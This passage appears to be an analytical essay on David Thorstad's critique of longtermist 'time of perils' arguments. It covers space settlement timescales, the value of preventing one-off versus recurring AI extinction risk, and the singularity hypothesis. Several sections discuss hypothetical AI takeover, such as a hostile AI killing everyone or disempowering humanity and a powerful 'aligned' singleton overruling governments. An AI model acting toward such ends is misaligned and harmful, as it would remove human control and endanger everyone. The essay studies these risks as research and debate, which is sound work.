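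Nobody knows whether any such disaster is possible. The post calls these risks highly theoretical, and its list includes faster-than-light travel and ideas dangerous enough to bring down civilizations. It also suggests that advanced civilizations might converge on similar values and agree not to run the fatal experiments. Ćirković calls the instability of the vacuum pure speculation and scorns the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres mentions. By his calculation, pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years or more and at least the energy contained in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. But a weapon could kill everyone living near those stars without moving them. His calculation also doesn't rule out self-replicating probes, which would need far less energy.

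These galactic dangers matter to the time of perils hypothesis because its strongest versions require risk to stay extremely low for millions of years, even as the number of people able to cause a disaster keeps growing. The dangers have little bearing on whether to settle Mars.

### How soon distance could help

Settlements in our own solar system would come first, and their supporters expect them fairly soon. Lankhof suggests in *Security Among The Stars* that settlement may be closer than we assume. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post estimated about a century, supposing that Musk's goal of a self-sustaining Mars settlement by the 2050s would take two or three times as long as planned.

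A self-sufficient settlement may be possible within a century, but there is little experience to support any date, and nobody has yet shown that people can live permanently without support from Earth. The longest stay on another world was about three days, by the crew of Apollo 17 on the Moon in 1972, and crews in orbit still depend on supplies from Earth. Even Ćirković mentions that humanity has failed to seriously colonize Antarctica, which has breathable air and unlimited frozen water.

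Thorstad can accept the estimate of a century, because his objection is that settlements this close would not protect humanity against the largest risks. He accepts that interstellar distances might, because if nothing travels faster than light, people spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe coming from another system. They could have that warning of a fleet of ships, but not of a harmful signal, which would arrive at the same time as the news of it. But he writes in *High risk, low reward* that this protection is "many millennia" away, much too far off to end the perilous period soon.

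Thorstad defended this timescale in the comments under his August 2022 forum post. The commenter who expected a Mars settlement within a century also suggested that the number of self-sustaining colonies might double every century. Thorstad pointed out that this would mean just over a million colonies in 2,000 years. The nearest star system is more than four light years away, so settling even a few dozen planets in that time would mean carrying enough people and supplies for each settlement across several light years. The commenter replied that people could instead live on asteroids or in large artificial habitats, and that perhaps ten colonies would be enough to reduce the risk from untargeted disasters to practically zero. That is plausible, but it doesn't cover the risk from a hostile AI, which would be a targeted disaster.

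Chappell complains that Thorstad seems to treat interstellar settlement within two millennia as impossible, and says he can't imagine being so confident about our technological limits even a few centuries from now. This is a little unfair, since Thorstad had told the commenter that he wouldn't rule out much faster settlement and that a philosopher was not well qualified to judge. But Thorstad's paper doesn't give the argument it needs for "many millennia".

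Interstellar settlement could come sooner. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus have put the median date for an interstellar mission at 2248, with a one in four chance that it happens by 2116. A ship that left in 2248 at 1% of the speed of light would reach the nearest star in the 2670s. If the risk until then were just over 16.3% a century, humanity would have a roughly 30% chance of surviving that long, compared with about a 3% chance of surviving 2,000 years. On those numbers, Chappell is right that Thorstad can't dismiss interstellar settlement simply because it would come too late.

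But the first colony around another star would not be safe from every threat from the Solar System. A probe carrying no people or life support could be much lighter and faster than the settlers' ship, and a radio signal would take only a little over four years to arrive. People would need to reach many more stars before they could count on some of them being beyond the range of such threats. Unless AI greatly speeds up settlement, that would take many more centuries, and at Ord's level of risk, humanity's remaining chance of survival would fall by about a sixth in each one.

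## What the critique implies for estimates of AI risk

AI is the largest danger in Ord's table, but many longtermists also expect it to end the time of perils. They hope that a superintelligent AI, if it doesn't kill us, will hold existential risk down permanently. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside in his papers on the time of perils. In the forum version of his argument, he wrote that if settlement and economic growth can't end the danger soon enough, more depends on the story about AI, so getting it right matters even more. When a commenter pressed him on it, he said he was leaving the question open.

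Thorstad's algebra is about how much it would be worth to prevent human extinction from AI, not how likely AI is to cause it. He takes a risk of 20% a century as an input, so his results can't show that 20% is too high. Someone who accepts every step of *High risk, low reward* can still believe that AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone this century. They may have to conclude that preventing this is worth less than they thought, but even that depends on whether the risk from AI comes back every century.

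### A danger that may come only once

Suppose that AI poses a one-off risk, a, this century, and that everything else poses a *background risk*, b, in this century and every later one. Without the risk from AI, the future would be worth v(1 − b)/b, as in the Simple Model. The risk from AI multiplies that value by 1 − a, so removing it is worth

v·a(1 − b)/b

If total risk is one in six and AI accounts for 10%, the background risk is about 7.4%, assuming the risks are independent. The table shows what it would be worth to remove the whole risk from AI:

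| One-off AI risk (a) | b = 7.4% | b = 1% | b = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0125v | 0.1v | 10v |
| 10% | 1.25v | 9.9v | 1,000v |
| 20% | 2.5v | 19.8v | 2,000v |

If AI poses a risk only once, doubling that risk doubles the value of removing it, but doubling the background risk more than halves that value. If AI instead posed a 10% risk in every century, removing this century's risk from AI would be worth only 0.56v, and the value could never exceed v, however dangerous AI was. So people who are pessimistic about AI have a stronger case for working on it if the danger comes only once, but pessimism about other risks still weakens their case.

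Background risk is one of the neglected factors that Thorstad (2023) discusses in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. His example is a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who asked what society would gain by spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. On the highest of their three sets of risk estimates, each extra year of life cost between 12.5 cents and $5. The cost rose to between $50 and $200 when Thorstad included a total extinction risk of 20% a century, and to between $250 and $1,000 when he also assumed that the money would reduce only this century's risk. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

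The same calculation gives a different answer for AI. Suppose $250 billion would cut a one-off 10% risk from AI by 1%. This borrows the biosecurity figure, and nobody knows whether it is realistic for AI. With a background risk of 7.4%, each extra year of life would cost about $20, well below Thorstad's benchmark. With a background risk of 0.01%, it would cost about four cents. Thorstad is right that ignoring background risk can greatly inflate a project's estimated value. But if AI poses a 10% risk, and money can reduce it at close to this price, the spending is worthwhile even without an astronomically valuable future.

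Since pessimism can weaken the longtermist case, Thorstad describes a "dialectical flip" in which people who argue that existential risk is high may be helping their opponents, and sceptics may be helping longtermists. If AI is a one-off danger, the value of removing the risk from it depends roughly on the ratio of that risk to background risk. If all of Ord's figures are a hundred times too high, removing the risk from AI is worth about 1.35v, slightly more than under his original figures. If only the AI figure is a hundred times too high, removing that risk is worth 0.0125v. So a critic who wants to show that longtermists overvalue work on AI safety has to argue that estimates of AI risk are more inflated than estimates of other risks.

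In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall defends treating AI as a one-off danger. The risk of nuclear war accumulates for as long as countries have the weapons, whereas superintelligence may be a transition that we either survive or don't. We also don't know whether superintelligence is possible. Rendall quotes Talbot Page's remark that with some catastrophic hypotheses "there is only one 'trial'", because either the hypothesis is true or it isn't. If a 10% estimate reflects this kind of uncertainty, the chance of catastrophe is still 10% after ten centuries, not the 65% we would get by compounding it every century.

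Uncertainty about background risk helps the longtermist too. Rendall discusses the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. If we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, our chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is 0.01%.

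But the danger from AI may recur, because companies keep building new systems and one safe system does not make the next one safe. Rendall concedes that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors. His argument that the danger is one-off therefore depends partly on the hope that AI will protect us.

### Could the same AI make everyone safe?

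A commenter under Thorstad's forum post argued that any AI able to wipe out people on other planets could also, if aligned with human interests, greatly reduce existential risk. This is a good challenge to anyone who is pessimistic about both AI and settlement, because a Mars colony would offer some protection against a weaker AI that couldn't reach it. Thorstad can avoid the dilemma because he doesn't believe in such a powerful AI and invokes it only to show what pessimists are committed to.

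The commenter's inference is still too quick, because protecting people is harder than killing them. An AI has to succeed only once to kill everyone, but to keep the risk at 0.01% a century it would have to stop nearly every engineered pathogen, major war and hostile AI for thousands of years. It would probably need power to watch laboratories and overrule governments, which people might refuse to grant. A system with such power would also be dangerous if its goals changed or a dictator captured it. If an aligned AI removed every other danger but had a 1% chance per century of going catastrophically wrong itself, getting safely through the arrival of AI would be worth about 10v, a hundredth of its value in the 0.01% case.

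Rendall thinks a benign *singleton*, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals, might neutralise the other risks. He would give a 5% or 10% probability to something ensuring our long-term survival, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he said it was just his subjective judgement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that background risk falls to 0.01% a century and a 95% chance that it stays at 7.4%. Removing a one-off 10% risk from AI is then worth about 51v, or about 101v if the chance of that fall is 10%, and almost all of this value comes from the guess that risk might fall.

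In Pierson and Gibert's *#18 David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of a bioethics podcast, Thorstad explained why he hadn't answered the argument that AI will end the time of perils. The longest written version he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs by a famous effective altruist. He also finds the argument strange, because pessimists blame rapidly improving technology for today's danger but expect the danger to fall sharply as technology keeps improving. Both views can be true, since some technology, such as vaccines, protects people. But he is right that someone needs to explain why protective technology would overtake destructive technology so decisively and then stay ahead.

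### Would AI bring distant settlement forward?

AI might also end the perils indirectly, by getting people to other stars much sooner. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who estimate a better than even chance that AI leads to at least a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. It also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave even odds that AI would speed up economic growth roughly tenfold by the end of this century but stressed how uncertain this was.

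If AI sped up progress towards interstellar flight tenfold, the Metaculus median for a first mission would move from 2248 to about 2048, assuming the forecasters had not already allowed for AI. A ship that left in 2048 at 1% of the speed of light would still not reach the nearest star until the 2470s. At 10% it would arrive around 2090, so an arrival this century would require AI to make ships much faster as well as bring the launch forward.

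In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described a far more ambitious scheme, in which self-replicating machines take Mercury apart to build solar collectors around the Sun. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy the probes could ever reach. Armstrong and Sandberg were calculating what physics might allow, not forecasting what will happen. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that ideas like self-replicating probes lack the kind of evidence that first impressed him about effective altruism.

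Human settlers would probably spread much more slowly than probes. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity begins expanding in a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad thinks settlers would have little reason to move on until their new world became crowded, which he assumes would take a thousand years. If stars are about five light years apart, the expansion then averages only 0.5% of the speed of light. With Tarsney's other assumptions unchanged, spending a million dollars to prevent extinction is better than spending it on global health only if extinction risk is below about 0.145% a century, compared with 1.34% for the faster expansion.

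Thorstad suggests that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill far more of the available space than humans would. They would not have to wait for a planet to fill up before expanding. This could produce an enormous future population, but it would protect humans only if some humans went too. Faster expansion would also not be enough without greater safety, because even the 1.34% threshold is far below a background risk of 7.4%.

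If we need advanced AI to settle other stars quickly, settlement would come too late to protect us from the transition to advanced AI, though it might help with later risks. If the risk of extinction were 7.4% a century, humanity would have a 93% chance of lasting one more century but only a 21% chance of lasting twenty. Bringing distant settlement forward by nearly two thousand years could therefore be very valuable if it prevented most of the remaining risks.

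### Are the estimates too high?

Thorstad thinks that people exaggerate the risk from AI, but for reasons unrelated to his model. He makes his main academic argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The *singularity hypothesis* is that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

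Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need much better evidence than their defenders have given. He expects progress to run into physical limits and argues that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold. He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks.

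These are strong objections to Bostrom's 18-month figure, but weaker ones to rapid progress in general. If the bottleneck example applied to research as a whole, a tenfold speed-up would mean a century of progress in a decade. The chess evidence is also less reassuring than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means those odds grow exponentially.

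Economic models help show which objection matters most. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers progress in software alone. In its model, φ measures how past progress affects further progress, λ measures the returns to research effort, and σ measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, software progress can become explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1, but human researchers could then have caused one without AI.

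Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.75. Good ideas are then getting harder to find, since a constant research effort brings slower and slower growth. AI researchers could still cause an explosion, but only if they could make up for a shortage of computing power. So Thorstad's point about ideas doesn't settle whether an explosion is possible, but his point about bottlenecks may. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds a sharp threshold for the returns to cumulative research, above which growth keeps accelerating and below which it slows down.

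AI could become dangerous without a singularity in the mathematical sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such a singularity requires infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time. If every round takes a year, there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is.

Two replies to the philosophical critics make similar arguments. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

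In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that people making this move were adding the word "weak" to back away from what they had originally said. That may be a fair complaint about some of them, but a weaker claim can still be true and alarming. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading AI companies' code and doing a growing share of their research, so it was already helping to improve AI, though how far this process can go is still uncertain.

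Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks how a less godlike AI would kill everyone. *Against the singularity hypothesis* points out that if AI improves more slowly, rivals have time to compete with it and people have time to react. He says Joseph Carlsmith's well-known 2021 report on AI risk does not argue at length that abilities such as hacking and social influence would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070. That claim needs strong support, since even deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad discusses Carlsmith's report further in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*.

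His scepticism also extends to the hope that AI will save us. He told Into AI Safety that anyone who expects AI to end the time of perils needs a singularity story to explain how it would become that powerful. If AI is less powerful than longtermists expect, it is less likely to kill us but also less likely to protect us, and both changes reduce the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. Someone who puts AI risk at 10% and expects survivors to face a risk of 0.01% a century values eliminating AI risk at 1,000v. If AI risk is instead 0.1% and the background risk stays at 7.4%, the value is 0.0125v, about 80,000 times less.

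Thorstad has a more general suspicion, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". People once feared that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change or nuclear war might soon wipe us out. As researchers studied these dangers, extinction from them came to look unlikely, and concern moved to the risks that are hardest to study, such as AI. Pierson and Gibert suggested that this shift might be reasonable, since those are the risks nobody has been able to rule out. Thorstad agreed that if total risk is high, it must come from such sources, but he sees no independent reason to think it is high. The shift is a good reason to distrust forecasters who have raised false alarms before. It is much weaker evidence about AI itself, because the rarity of asteroids has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

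The interviewers also asked Thorstad about other people's estimates of existential risk. In surveys, ordinary Americans and Chinese people put it at between one in 20 and one in seven. Experts put it at one in 20 this century, and forecasters with strong records on short-term questions put it at one in 100. Thorstad replied that individual answers vary widely, that a few high guesses can pull up an average, and that success over a year or two doesn't show an ability to forecast a century. The point about averages doesn't apply to medians, but the other two are fair.

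These objections are equally fair against low estimates. Thorstad is reluctant to give a number, though he has said his own would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's one in six, or roughly one in 600. He told Into AI Safety that he was hesitant to forecast AI at all, and that sceptics had embarrassed themselves by saying AI would never do things that it did six months later. Even a one in 600 chance of extinction this century would mean more than 13 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If AI accounted for most of that risk, it would deserve serious attention even from people who give no weight to the distant future.
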